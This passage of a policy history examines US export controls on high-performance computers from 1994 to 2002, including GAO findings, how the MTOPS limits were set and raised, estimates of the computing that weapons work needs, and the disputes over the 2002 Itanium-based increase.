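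Officials seldom imposed the full regime in later years. According to BIS, about 90 percent of licences for tier 3 countries carried a standard plan. A military buyer or a university would probably also need its own government to certify the plan. The exporter could brief the foreign ministry and find the right office, but could not handle the signed document. The buyer had to deliver it to its government, which passed it to the American embassy. For sales to China, the exporter also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry, which issued certificates only for legal entities under Chinese law.

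Enforcement was lighter than the list of conditions suggests. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they may have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for the safeguards, although it presumably wanted further orders from the customer it was monitoring.

### Visits after delivery

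The government carried out one check itself, the post-shipment verification, in which officials visited the buyer to see whether the computer was there. The 1998 defence act extended these visits to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a tier 3 country, with or without a licence.

A visit could reveal that a buyer had moved or resold a machine, but not what the machine had been calculating. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide this, and that the visitors had no computer-specific training. Finding out would have required experts to examine the computer's internal data, which would have been expensive and far more intrusive than most hosts would accept.

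Britain, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors, but carried out the checks on exported computers themselves and sent the results to Washington. China allowed no visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them, and the Commerce Department did not go back to check computers delivered before then. During GAO's study, the Chinese government refused GAO auditors access to one of three sites they had asked to see in Beijing.

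Michael Garcia, Commerce's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified in January 2002 that even under the agreement, the Chinese government dictated the schedule of visits. GAO reported that more than 700 checks were outstanding as a result, which meant the US government had not confirmed where those computers were.

### What the government approved, 1997–1999

The best count of sales to tier 3 covers the period after notification began. GAO found that the government approved exports of 4,092 high-performance computers to these countries between 18 November 1997 and 27 August 1999. This figure includes both licensed sales and sales that no agency objected to after the exporter gave notice. GAO separately counted the computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that had needed a licence. Needing a licence was a sign that the buyer or the use might be sensitive.

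| Country | Approved | Licensed as possibly sensitive | Highest rating approved (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,924 | 48 | 24,750 |
| Russia | 503 | 3 | 16,063 |
| Israel | 458 | 4 | 10,440 |
| Saudi Arabia | 212 | 2 | 28,980 |
| United Arab Emirates | 191 | 1 | 12,063 |
| India | 113 | 79 | 11,873 |
| Other tier 3 countries | 691 | 4 | 21,630 |
| Total | 4,092 | 141 | 28,980 |

The machines averaged 3,568 MTOPS, in the range where the decision depended on who the buyer was. Only 3.4 percent of approvals were for countries that GAO classed as sensitive. India accounted for more than half of those, but less than 3 percent of all approvals.

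The count measures how often an exporter or an agency recognised a sensitive buyer, so it does not establish that Indian buyers were mostly military or that Chinese buyers almost never were. China's low share could mean that few military users were buying, or that many passed as civilians. GAO had earlier found that the two were hard to tell apart, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss. GAO did not examine each licence, and Commerce called the estimate misleading. The totals also include processors for upgrades, and some approved machines may never have shipped.

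### The end of the dual limit

On 3 August 2000, President Clinton announced a single limit for civilian and military buyers in tier 3, replacing separate limits for each. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the new limit, 28,000 MTOPS, into effect on 13 October. The government explained that the limits had been separate because four-processor and eight-processor computers differed in how easily buyers could get, assemble or upgrade them. It said this difference had disappeared because processors, circuit boards and operating systems had become widely available.

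This explanation fits the limits announced in 1999 better than the original pair. The new limits, 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilians, closely matched the expected ratings of servers with four and eight of Intel's next Xeon chips. In 1996, the administration had presented the split as a way to focus on dangerous buyers. By 2000, it justified the limits by what any buyer could obtain, which left no reason for a separate military limit once both sizes of server were easy to get.

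Even for computers below the performance limit, exporters had to consider who the buyer was, and they needed a licence if they knew or had reason to know that a computer would be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles.

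## Estimating how much computing weapons work needs

Exporters could use the CTP formula and the country tiers to work out whether a sale needed a licence, but neither explained why the limit should be 7,000 MTOPS rather than 700 or 70,000. Goodman and colleagues tried to provide a reason in 1995, arguing that a limit is worth having only if some important military task needs more computing power than a hostile buyer can get without permission. If the task needs less, the buyer will do it on uncontrolled machines, and the limit will cost exporters sales without protecting anything.

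Goodman and colleagues used their three premises (military need, capable adversaries and controllable machines) to set a lower and an upper bound for the limit, which officials could recalculate every year. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, who replaced Burkhart, repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998).

### The lower and upper bounds

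The lower bound is the rating of the fastest computer that a hostile country can obtain despite the controls. The country might build the machine itself, as India set out to do after its weather bureau installed a Cray in 1986 under conditions that kept other Indian scientists away from it. By 1992 Indian engineers had built the Param 8600 from Intel chips and transputers. Its peak of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second was more than nine times that of the Cray-1.

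A country could also buy Western machines that had sold too widely for anyone to track, and by 1995 these were faster than nearly every machine built in India, Russia or China. The fastest of these were servers in which many processors shared one memory. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge servers, many through dealers. Owners could add processor boards themselves, so even if the company knew where a server was, it might not know how fast it had become.

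Goodman and colleagues estimated that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, as owners began to resell it, so they could forecast the lower bound from products already on sale. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Goodman and colleagues based the upper bound on military tasks, which they called applications. Each application has a minimum, the performance of the slowest computer that would still give a useful result. For a problem of fixed size, this minimum tends to fall as programmers find better methods. They pictured the applications as stalactites growing down toward the rising performance of uncontrollable computers. Once an uncontrollable computer can do a task, export controls can no longer deny anyone the hardware for it, so the upper bound is the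 lowest minimum that uncontrollable computers have not yet reached.

In 1995 they found a group of research and development applications that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000. Setting these against their forecasts shows how a usable range opens and closes:

| Date | Fastest uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | Lowest application group above it | Range for a useful limit |
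|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 7,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 7,500–10,000 |
| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | neither group | none |

In mid-1995, officials could have enforced a limit of 6,000 MTOPS that covered both the research applications and the military operations. At 3,000, they would have been trying to control machines that anyone could buy. At 8,000, they would have released computers capable of some of the research applications. By 1997 a limit of 6,000 would have been unenforceable, and only the military operations would still have been worth protecting. Once uncontrollable machines passed 16,000 MTOPS, no limit could have kept either group out of reach, and a workable limit would have become possible again only if new applications with higher minimums appeared.

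Goodman and colleagues left the choice within the range to policymakers. Cautious officials could set the limit near the lower bound and control every computer they could. Others could set it just below the least demanding application on the list, since computers under that limit would not help a buyer with any listed task. Officials who also wanted to help exporters could set it above a few applications if many customers wanted computers at that level. The mistake to avoid was setting the limit just above a large group of applications. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the government chose 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the mid-1995 range.

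In 1998 GAO criticised the lower bound, saying that the 1995 study offered no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had listed the features that make a computer hard to track, such as small size, low price and sales through dealers, but gave only vague cut-offs. The manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The team had also argued that tighter controls would cost too much, but had not calculated the cost.

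Goodman and colleagues had conceded that controllability was partly subjective, because it depends on how much trouble a government will accept. GAO's objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the trend. If a server became uncontrollable after three years instead of two, the range would have closed about a year later.

### The catalogue of applications

The 1995 study's team asked people who worked on military applications to name the smallest computer that would be enough for their work, then looked up its MTOPS rating. The team also used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, which they found useful for its coverage but less precise than they wanted.

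The applications grouped at 10,000 MTOPS included weather forecasting detailed and prompt enough for military operations, the design and testing of acoustic sensors, defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and battlefield surveillance. Several of these needed that much computing power because their results had to be ready by a deadline. A ship under attack, for example, has very little time to track an incoming missile before it hits.

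The Commerce Department presented the 1998 study as part of President Clinton's policy of periodically reviewing computer controls. The study listed many American defence applications and the performance levels at which they had run. According to GAO, 172 of them had run on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS. The Cox Committee, the House select committee that investigated transfers of American technology to China, gave a similar count by performance range in *High Performance Computers* (1999).

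| Performance (MTOPS) | US defence applications |
|---|---|
| Below 2,000 | 61 |
| 2,000–7,000 | 24 |
| 7,000–10,000 | 8 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 30 |
| 20,000–30,000 | 47 |
| Above 30,000 | 22 |

Of the 192 applications, 85 ran on computers below 7,000 MTOPS, which civilian buyers in tier 3 could get without a licence. By the reasoning of the 1995 study, 20,000 MTOPS was a good limit because 69 applications ran above it, while a limit of 30,000 would have covered only 22. When the government raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 in 2000, it stopped covering the 47 applications that GAO counted between 20,000 and 28,000, although the president's report to Congress mentioned few of them.

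Counting applications gives a trivial one the same weight as a vital one. The Cox Committee warned that nobody could judge an application's importance from its MTOPS figure.

### Machines used and machines needed

The more serious weakness is that researchers run a program on whatever computer they have. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that people solving a problem used the computing power available to them, and used more if they could get it. An application listed at 21,000 MTOPS may therefore have needed only 3,000 and run on a bigger machine because the laboratory owned one. The number of applications listed between 20,000 and 30,000 MTOPS, 47, may partly reflect which computers the laboratories had bought.

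Goodman, Wolcott and Homer acknowledged this limit, writing that if the catalogue listed no example of an application at some performance level, readers should not conclude that no version of it could run there. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues had already distinguished the minimum computer needed to design the F-22 fighter from the computer that engineers actually used and the fastest one available. Engineers move to faster computers as these appear, while the minimum for the original problem falls, so a list of computers in use overstates the need by more each year.

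Engineers have good reasons to use faster computers than they need. The Cox Committee pointed out that long runs leave expensive staff and facilities idle, so a fast computer can pay for itself. Goodman and colleagues added that engineers who get their results overnight stay focused on one problem, try more variations and reach better designs.

Suppose a run takes 10 hours on a 10,000 MTOPS machine. On a 2,000 MTOPS machine it would take 50 hours, if both reach the same fraction of their rated speed. A forecast for tomorrow's weather would then arrive too late to use, so the forecaster needs a minimum speed. An aircraft designer would mostly just prefer the faster machine, because the slower one would give the same answer 40 hours later, a delay that a government with plenty of engineers and few computers might accept.

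The difference determines whether the usable range ever closes. In 1995 the team expected uncontrollable computers to pass both of its application groups by the end of the decade. A few years later, the committee counted 69 applications above 20,000 MTOPS, so there seemed to be plenty left to protect. Many of the 69 were probably old problems worked out in finer detail, and the committee expected the same to happen above 30,000 MTOPS as faster machines came on the market. A catalogue compiled this way will always contain entries near the top of the range, because someone will be using the fastest computers for something. It therefore cannot show that the military need has gone, even if a hostile country could do everything that mattered on ordinary machines.

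The 1995 interviews came closer to the right question, because the team asked people what they needed instead of recording what they used. But the interviewees were Americans accustomed to American equipment. The 1998 study acknowledged that other countries might use cleverer methods that needed less computing.

Goodman and colleagues had recommended keeping a list of the applications that could not run satisfactorily on uncontrollable computers, and removing each application once it could. They considered this list the proper justification for having controls at all. In 2002 Defense officials told GAO that they kept no inventory of national security applications, doubted its value and thought it might be impossible to compile. GAO found from Defense's own figures that computers rated at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the department's computing requirements. The licence limit had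 been set at 190,000 MTOPS that January, so it covered at most the remaining 2 percent, though these might have included some of the most important work.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were the main official reason for the controls, but the computing needed to design these weapons is especially hard to express as one number. Designers have no deadline like a missile defence system's, and how much computing they need depends heavily on what they have learned from nuclear tests.

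Weapons designers check a warhead simulation by comparing its results with those of a past test. The further a new design departs from those they have tested, the less they can trust the simulation. More computing power lets them include more of the physics and repeat the calculation many times, changing one uncertain value each time to see how much it affects the result.

Early warheads needed little computing because their designs were simple and their makers could test them by exploding them. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that a new nuclear state would probably be able to build only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. According to GAO, the department also found that how much a fast computer would help depended even more on good test data than on the weapon's complexity.

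The Cox Committee published estimates, in MTOPS, that combine the two factors:

| Test data available | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| Some | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Little or none | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | over 1,000,000 |

"Some" meant between one and six tests for each class of warhead. A country counted as having little or no data if it had carried out only a few proof-of-concept tests, or had never tested the design after its components had aged for ten years.

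For advanced weapons, the estimate rises from 400 MTOPS to more than a million as test data become scarcer. The committee placed China in all three rows of that column because it was unsure how much relevant data China had for each design and whether China had obtained American or Russian test codes. Any estimate of China's computing needs could therefore be only as accurate as the intelligence about its tests.

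A limit of 7,000 MTOPS falls inside three of the nine ranges. Five lie entirely below it, including every estimate for rudimentary weapons. A single Pentium III Xeon processor from 1999, rated at 1,283 MTOPS, was enough for most of these. Johnston recounts that in 1989 Senator John Glenn warned that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding or even assembling a device. By the committee's figures, a country with no test data could have done the computing for a simple weapon on ordinary computers that the limits could not keep it from getting. For an advanced weapon, it would have needed far more computing than any machine near the limit could provide.

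Maintaining old warheads without nuclear tests needs the most computing. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a country would have to rely on simulations and permitted experiments to decide whether ageing weapons still worked. The committee said that predicting the effects of ageing, or of major changes to a design, required three-dimensional models and computers of at least a million MTOPS. Two-dimensional models could be enough for smaller changes, and computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for this work.

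Three-dimensional models need far more computing than two-dimensional ones, largely because they have more points to calculate. A two-dimensional grid with 200 points on each side has 40,000 points, and a three-dimensional one has 8 million, 200 times as many. The committee's figures for the two kinds of model differ by a factor of 100 to 500. In the 1995 study's terms, full three-dimensional modelling is the nuclear application with the clearest minimum computing requirement, and in 1999 that minimum was far above the performance of any uncontrolled machine. A limit well above 7,000 MTOPS would still have covered the machines needed for it.

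The committee's best-known figure is much lower, at 2,000 MTOPS. It said that computers at or above that speed were not necessary for designing warheads but could be used for it. It also thought that machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS might help China exploit, without further tests, the American warhead designs it accused China of stealing, though it acknowledged that the precise value of these machines was unclear. US export rules also treated 2,000 MTOPS as the start of the high-performance class, so the figure may reflect which computers were controlled more than any change in what a designer could do.

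In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, concluded that computers with an "effective performance" of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers in examining likely gaps in their programme. This figure is higher than the committee's but compatible with it, because a machine can be usable without being significantly useful. Neither figure is the kind of minimum Goodman and colleagues were looking for, a level below which the work fails.

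If "effective" means delivered speed, the equivalent CTP rating is higher. Under the weights that Commerce adopted in 2006, to deliver 10,000 MTOPS an ordinary machine would need a peak of about 33,000 and a vector supercomputer about 11,000. Both figures are below the 85,000 MTOPS limit for tier 3 that was in force until January 2002.

The National Nuclear Security Administration had a good argument against looking only for the minimum computing needed. More computing lets a weapons programme finish its studies sooner and shortens the time before a full-scale test, even if slower machines could do the same work. Goodman and colleagues also accepted that it was worth making rivals spend more time, money and effort than American scientists did. Simulation was a further concern because it could replace live tests and large manufacturing operations that American intelligence would otherwise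 observe, according to a 2001 government assessment summarised by GAO.

These arguments support having a control but make its level harder to choose. If every increase in speed helps a weapons programme a little, there is no sudden jump in benefit at which to set the limit. Officials must instead decide how many lost sales a given delay is worth, and neither the catalogue nor the nuclear estimates include a value for delay.

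### What a buyer needs besides a computer

A country with a fast computer still needs software, people who understand the results, data to check them against, and factories that can build what it designs. Goodman and colleagues gave the example of a country that could design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer but not manufacture it. The Cox Committee found that China's application software lagged further behind world standards than its computers did, and that China would also need weapons test data and quality-controlled production to get the full benefit of American machines.

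Software could also be the larger obstacle because a country cannot always buy it. The American codes for simulating warheads were secret, and designers had refined them against the results of many tests. Russia had a long record of testing, so the Energy Department thought fast computers would add less to Russia's programme, mainly more confidence in its existing weapons. India and Pakistan had less experience, but after their tests of May 1998 gave them new measurements to check their simulations against, the department thought they might make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range.

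The 1995 study therefore needed evidence about each country to show that an adversary was capable. The Commerce and Defense departments had asked for this evidence when they commissioned the study, but it discussed only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government's data were insufficient to assess other countries. For the 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked the national security agencies which countries could productively use such computers, and for which applications. They received "few answers" and concluded that the government did not appear to be collecting the information systematically.

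According to GAO, part of the problem was that nobody had told the Defense Department to assess the threat before the 1996 rules, so it did not. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how countries of concern could use fast computers to design and improve nuclear weapons, but officials did not use it to set the limits. The Energy Department's 1998 study appeared two and a half years after the rules, and only because a House committee had asked for it.

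The government eventually had such an assessment only for nuclear weapons. GAO reported in 1998 that the government had not identified how particular countries might use the computers for cryptology, conventional weapons or military operations, or at what performance levels.

The 1998 study therefore made only a qualified case for the controls. It found many military applications, but it was increasingly difficult to name any that strongly met all three conditions: the application was extremely important, a hostile country was likely to pursue it, and the work would be severely delayed without a computer that governments could still control. The study concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. GAO recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern were using high-performance computers, and at what levels. The department had not done so by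 August 2002, and in the meantime presidents had raised the limits five more times.

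## How the limits were raised as ordinary processors improved

Officials had no military requirement that could fix the limit, so they came to base it on what the computer industry was about to sell. Between February 1994 and January 2002 they raised it seven times, from 195 MTOPS to 190,000, which GAO called a nearly thousandfold increase. For most of the later increases, they asked manufacturers which processors and servers would sell in large numbers within about six months, and set the limit just above those machines.

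### Seven increases

In *Computers* (1994), the Bureau of Export Administration made the first increase, raising the definition of a supercomputer to 1,500 MTOPS on 24 February 1994. Japan had accepted that level, and the bureau said the United States was still seeking 2,000. Some accounts give 2,000 as the new level, but that figure entered the rules only in January 1996, as the limit for military buyers in tier 3. Officials later dated the whole revision to 1993, when the administration was pursuing it.

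The rule that set the 1,500 MTOPS line also required exporters to get a licence above 260 MTOPS for China, above 500 for countries on a special nuclear non-proliferation list, and above 1,000 for most others. The table below uses 1,500 as the old value for 1996, as GAO does, but this understates how far the 1996 rules loosened controls on sales to China.

| In force | Tier | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | Stated reason |
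|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 1994 | all (no tiers yet) | 195 | 1,500 | agreement with Japan |
| 22 Jan 1996 | 1 | 1,500 | none | avoid impeding legitimate exports |
| 22 Jan 1996 | 2 | 1,500 | 10,000 | many strategic uses from 10,000 up |
| 22 Jan 1996 | 3, civilian | 1,500 | 7,000 | computers up to this level widely available within two years |
| 22 Jan 1996 | 3, military | 1,500 | 2,000 | concentrate controls on military buyers and weapons programmes |
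| 3 Aug 1999 | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | rapid change in computer technology |
| 3 Aug 1999 | 3, civilian | 7,000 | 12,300 | rapid change in computer technology |
| 23 Jan 2000 | 3, military | 2,000 | 6,500 | wide sale made computers up to this level uncontrollable |
| 10 Mar 2000 | 2 | 20,000 | 33,000 | advances in microprocessors |
| 10 Mar 2000 | 3, civilian | 12,300 | 20,000 | advances in microprocessors |
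| 14 Aug 2000 | 3, military | 6,500 | 12,500 | computers up to this level widely available |
| 13 Oct 2000 | 2 | 33,000 | 45,000 | advances in microprocessors |
| 13 Oct 2000 | 3, civilian | 20,000 | 28,000 | computers up to this level widely available |
| 13 Oct 2000 | 3, military | 12,500 | 28,000 | four- and eight-processor machines now equally easy to get |
| 19 Jan 2001 | 2 | 45,000 | none (merged into tier 1) | these countries posed no security threat |
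| 19 Jan 2001 | 3 | 28,000 | 85,000 | wide availability, including clusters of personal computers |
| announced Jan 2002 | 3 | 85,000 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected to be widely available in early 2002 |

Some countries also gained by changing tier. Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland moved from tier 2 to tier 1 in 1999, and Lithuania went straight from tier 3 to tier 1 in 2001.

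The limit for tier 4 did not change. It was still 6 MTOPS in 2001, when the newest mass-market processor was rated at about a thousand times that, so it covered practically every computer on sale. According to Commerce's 2002 report on foreign policy controls, the department approved 32 licences for listed computers in fiscal year 2001, including three for lower-level machines going to civilian users in Syria.

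### How fast the limit rose

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase that amounts to one doubling about every 15 months. The rise was uneven. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration wanted a policy that would hold for 18 to 24 months, but the limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. From the 12,300 MTOPS that President Clinton announced in July 1999, it then doubled about every 8 months until January 2002.

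The limit for military buyers rose even faster, from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS over the same six years, doubling about every 11 months. One reason was the introduction in October 2000 of a single limit for civilian and military buyers. It was more than double the previous military limit of 12,500 MTOPS, which had been in force for 60 days.

The limits rose quickly after mid-1999 partly because they had fallen behind ordinary machines. An eight-processor Pentium server of 1999 rated 8,983 MTOPS, which was above the old limit, and several large companies made such servers. Even the raised limit of 12,300 MTOPS was below the 16,000 MTOPS that Goodman and colleagues had expected uncontrollable computers to exceed before 2000.

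The limits rose not only because processors improved but also because officials began to count larger computers as ordinary. They based the August 2000 limit on an eight-processor server and the January 2002 limit, which was 6.8 times as high, on a 32-processor server. Because CTP scores rise almost in proportion to the number of processors, the larger server accounted for a factor of about four and faster chips for only about 1.7.

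### How officials chose a new level

In its January 1996 rule, the government expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years, and so beyond its control. It still hoped to restrict computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more, which it said had a significant number of strategic uses. Later rules included no comparable threshold for strategic uses. In 1999 the civilian limit for tier 3 passed 10,000 MTOPS, and from then on the bureau justified each new level by citing technical progress and wide availability.

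The forecasts also became shorter. In July 1999 Clinton promised to review the limits every six months. Before each review, companies gave the government the MTOPS ratings of the mass-market processors they expected to produce in the next half-year. Commerce officials then judged which machines would be impossible to control once these processors were on sale, and chose a limit slightly above them.

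GAO described how this worked in August 2000. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Companies expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn, and expected a new generation of eight-processor machines, rated at 26,000, to be widely available in early 2001. They projected making tens of thousands of their chips and systems a month. Officials therefore set the tier 3 limit at 28,000, 8 percent above the eight-processor machine.

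The margin was too thin to last. An eight-processor server built from the autumn's new processor, at about 6,000 MTOPS per chip, would rate about 48,000, so the limit would be too low as soon as manufacturers sold one in quantity. The limit lasted 14 weeks. A wider margin would have meant fewer revisions, but it would also have lifted controls on machines that were still uncommon and perhaps controllable.

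Officials could change the limits this often because the Bureau of Export Administration exempted the rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment, on the ground that they concerned military or foreign affairs. Between August 1999 and January 2001, four rules took effect on the day of publication. The first, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999), forecast that the next tier 2 limit would be 32,000 to 36,000 MTOPS, after a review in six months. The next rule (Federal Register, 2000) set it at 33,000.

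For the January 2001 increase to 85,000 MTOPS, the Bureau of Export Administration used a different argument, based partly on the computing power that buyers could get from clusters of personal computers. A month earlier, GAO had criticised the president's reports for ignoring clusters, some of which, it noted, had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that the government should rethink the control. The administration instead tripled the limit, in a rule that took effect on the last full day of Clinton's presidency.

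The forecasting method tended to push limits upward. It relied mainly on information from companies that gained from higher limits. Those companies would object at the next review if a forecast had been too low, but had no such reason to report one that had been too high. Officials never lowered a limit in these eight years.

### The Itanium forecast of 2002

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, asked the Commerce Department in a letter to raise the limit. Its co-chairman was the director of government affairs at the computer maker Unisys. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. They added that China was the most important market in the long term, and that foreign competitors would capture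 it if the limit stayed at 85,000 MTOPS.

In his report to Congress of 28 December 2001, President Bush adopted the forecast. He listed ten companies as makers of the 32-processor servers and justified the new limit on the grounds that these servers would be widely available. He announced the change in January 2002, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) published its rule on 8 March.

GAO then contacted the ten companies. As of May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server:

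| Company | Country | Producing a 32-processor Itanium server, May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | United States | yes |
| Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM | United States | no |
| Bull | France | no |
| Fujitsu-Siemens | Japan and Germany | no |
| Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC | Japan | no |

Company representatives told GAO that they would not introduce these servers in 2002, or had no plans to make them, because there was too little software and too small a market for machines that powerful. According to data from a market research firm, no manufacturer shipped one in the first quarter of that year.

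The result is more damaging than one out of ten suggests, because Congress had asked the president to show how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries, and none of the five foreign companies made one. The only company that did was Unisys, an American company whose executive helped to lead the coalition that had asked for the increase. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Unisys did build the server, but the government had taken a forecast for a whole industry from people with a stake in the answer.

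Commerce could test such claims through a foreign availability assessment, in which officials determine whether buyers can get comparable goods from non-US sources in quantities that would make the US control ineffective. The law did not require an assessment in this case, and Commerce officials told GAO they had skipped it because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources. Instead, staff met with companies and other agencies and looked at the manufacturers' websites. GAO reviewed the material they collected and found little that was not already in the coalition's letter.

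Neither the president's report nor the regulations defined "widely available," so there was no agreed number of servers that would have made the forecast true. Commerce had been harder to persuade in a similar situation, when makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment gave it evidence that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations and it did not accept their case.

Defense officials who had worked on the president's report told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS level was based on the market and on the administration's view of what it could control, not on the military uses of such computers.

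GAO argued that the president's report should have assessed the effect on security, because computers at or below the new limit met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing requirements. The State Department complained that GAO had not considered what this figure implied for any remaining control, and argued that most weapons design could already run on uncontrolled machines. Neither side could tell from the figure how much the increase itself had released from control, because GAO gave no matching percentage for the old limit of 85,000. The increase would have mattered little if computers below 85,000 already met 95 percent of the requirements, but a great deal if they met only 60 percent.

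### The arguments over raising the limits

Evidence from 2001 gives only weak support to manufacturers' argument that a low limit lost them sales without denying buyers anything, because buyers would go to foreign suppliers. Commerce received 16 applications that year for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India. GAO concluded that losing these sales would not materially affect American manufacturers.

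The number of applications is limited evidence because it leaves out sales that companies never pursued. Manufacturers also worried about the next generation of servers, since licensing could become a serious burden if ordinary products exceeded the limit. In fiscal year 2001, the 32 approved licences were worth $96.9 million, about $3 million each. Commerce returned another 39 applications without action, mostly because the exporter had not needed a licence, which suggests the rules had become hard to follow even for the companies that used them.

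Manufacturers and officials also argued that ordinary computers had become impossible to control. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed one increase, apparently the one in February 2000, as a "temporary reprieve" from a system it called "badly broken". It asked Congress to let presidents change the limits more freely and quickly.

The argument was strong for servers with four or eight processors, which several companies made from parts that anyone could buy. It was much weaker for the 32-processor Itanium server that set the limit in 2002. Commerce wrote in its 2002 report that controls raised no particular enforcement concerns as long as they covered the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers. The Itanium server fitted that description in early 2002.

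Both the Clinton and Bush administrations presented higher limits as good for security as well as trade. Clinton's reports to Congress in 2000 maintained that the United States needed to keep its technological advantage in designing and producing microprocessors and computers. If sales abroad helped to pay for that advantage, a limit that blocked them could weaken US security. This argument may well be right, but it supports any increase, so officials could not use it to choose between a limit of 28,000 MTOPS and one of 190,000.

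The critics mainly complained that presidents had not done the analysis Congress required in the 1998 defence act. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had asked GAO whether the licensing process still protected national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run at up to 28,000 MTOPS. Officials at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was responsible for that part of the report, said they had no resources for their own review. They had taken three of ten categories of application from the 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer.

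According to GAO, the December 2001 report dismissed the danger by arguing that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries without the knowledge to use them. It did not discuss Russia or China, although the 2000 reports had said both had the expertise to use such machines for work on submarines and advanced aircraft.

Commerce rejected GAO's findings in July 2002. Secretary Donald Evans wrote that the administration had carried out a thorough review, with contributions from the other departments, and had consulted foreign governments. The department also claimed to have analysed the worldwide market, but it supplied no documents when GAO asked for the analysis.

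Commerce's more substantial defence was that GAO had missed the point of the Itanium forecast. It argued that buyers could reach high performance whether or not anyone sold a 32-processor server, because Itanium chips were in volume production and the equipment and software for clusters were easy to obtain. Commerce conceded that the market for these servers might not have developed as quickly as expected. It also described the criteria in the 1998 act as "static" and quoted GAO's earlier finding that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

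GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to operate, so a country that could buy a single 190,000 MTOPS machine would avoid those drawbacks. It also noted that the president's report to Congress had not used Commerce's argument about clusters, and had only promised to assess their impact in a later review. If clusters had made the control useless, that would have justified abolishing the limit but would not have explained why it should be 190,000 MTOPS.

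GAO argued convincingly that the forecast was wrong and that the required analysis was missing. It did not show that the increase had given any country a particular military capability, and it could hardly have done so without the security assessments that the Defense Department had failed to complete.

### The breach with the Wassenaar partners

American rules set two performance levels for computers. The first, in the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods, determined which computers were controlled and followed the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The second was the upper limit of the licence exception, which the United States set alone. In March 2000, for example, the bureau raised the first level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS to match a Wassenaar decision, while the exception's limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose to 20,000. American companies could therefore ship many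 computers on the common list without an individual licence.

By 2002 the gap was much wider, with the Wassenaar level at 28,000 MTOPS and the American exception for tier 3 at 190,000, nearly seven times as high. The United States had raised its limit without first getting the other members' agreement, and GAO found that some had complained. Commerce officials acknowledged that not all members had licence exceptions in their own rules, so a European manufacturer might need a licence to sell China a server that an American competitor could ship without one. State Department officials told GAO that the episode might make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

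Commerce denied that it had left the common level, arguing that the formal American threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS and the higher figure was only an exception. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same, since exporters no longer needed a licence for computers below 190,000 MTOPS.

According to Commerce, most of the other Wassenaar members wanted to take computer hardware off the list altogether, and at their December 2001 meeting the European Union proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit. The American delegation refused, partly because the 1998 act required the United States to use MTOPS, and urged the others to adopt a limit of 190,000 MTOPS instead. At the same time, the United States was giving its own companies a more generous exemption from the control.

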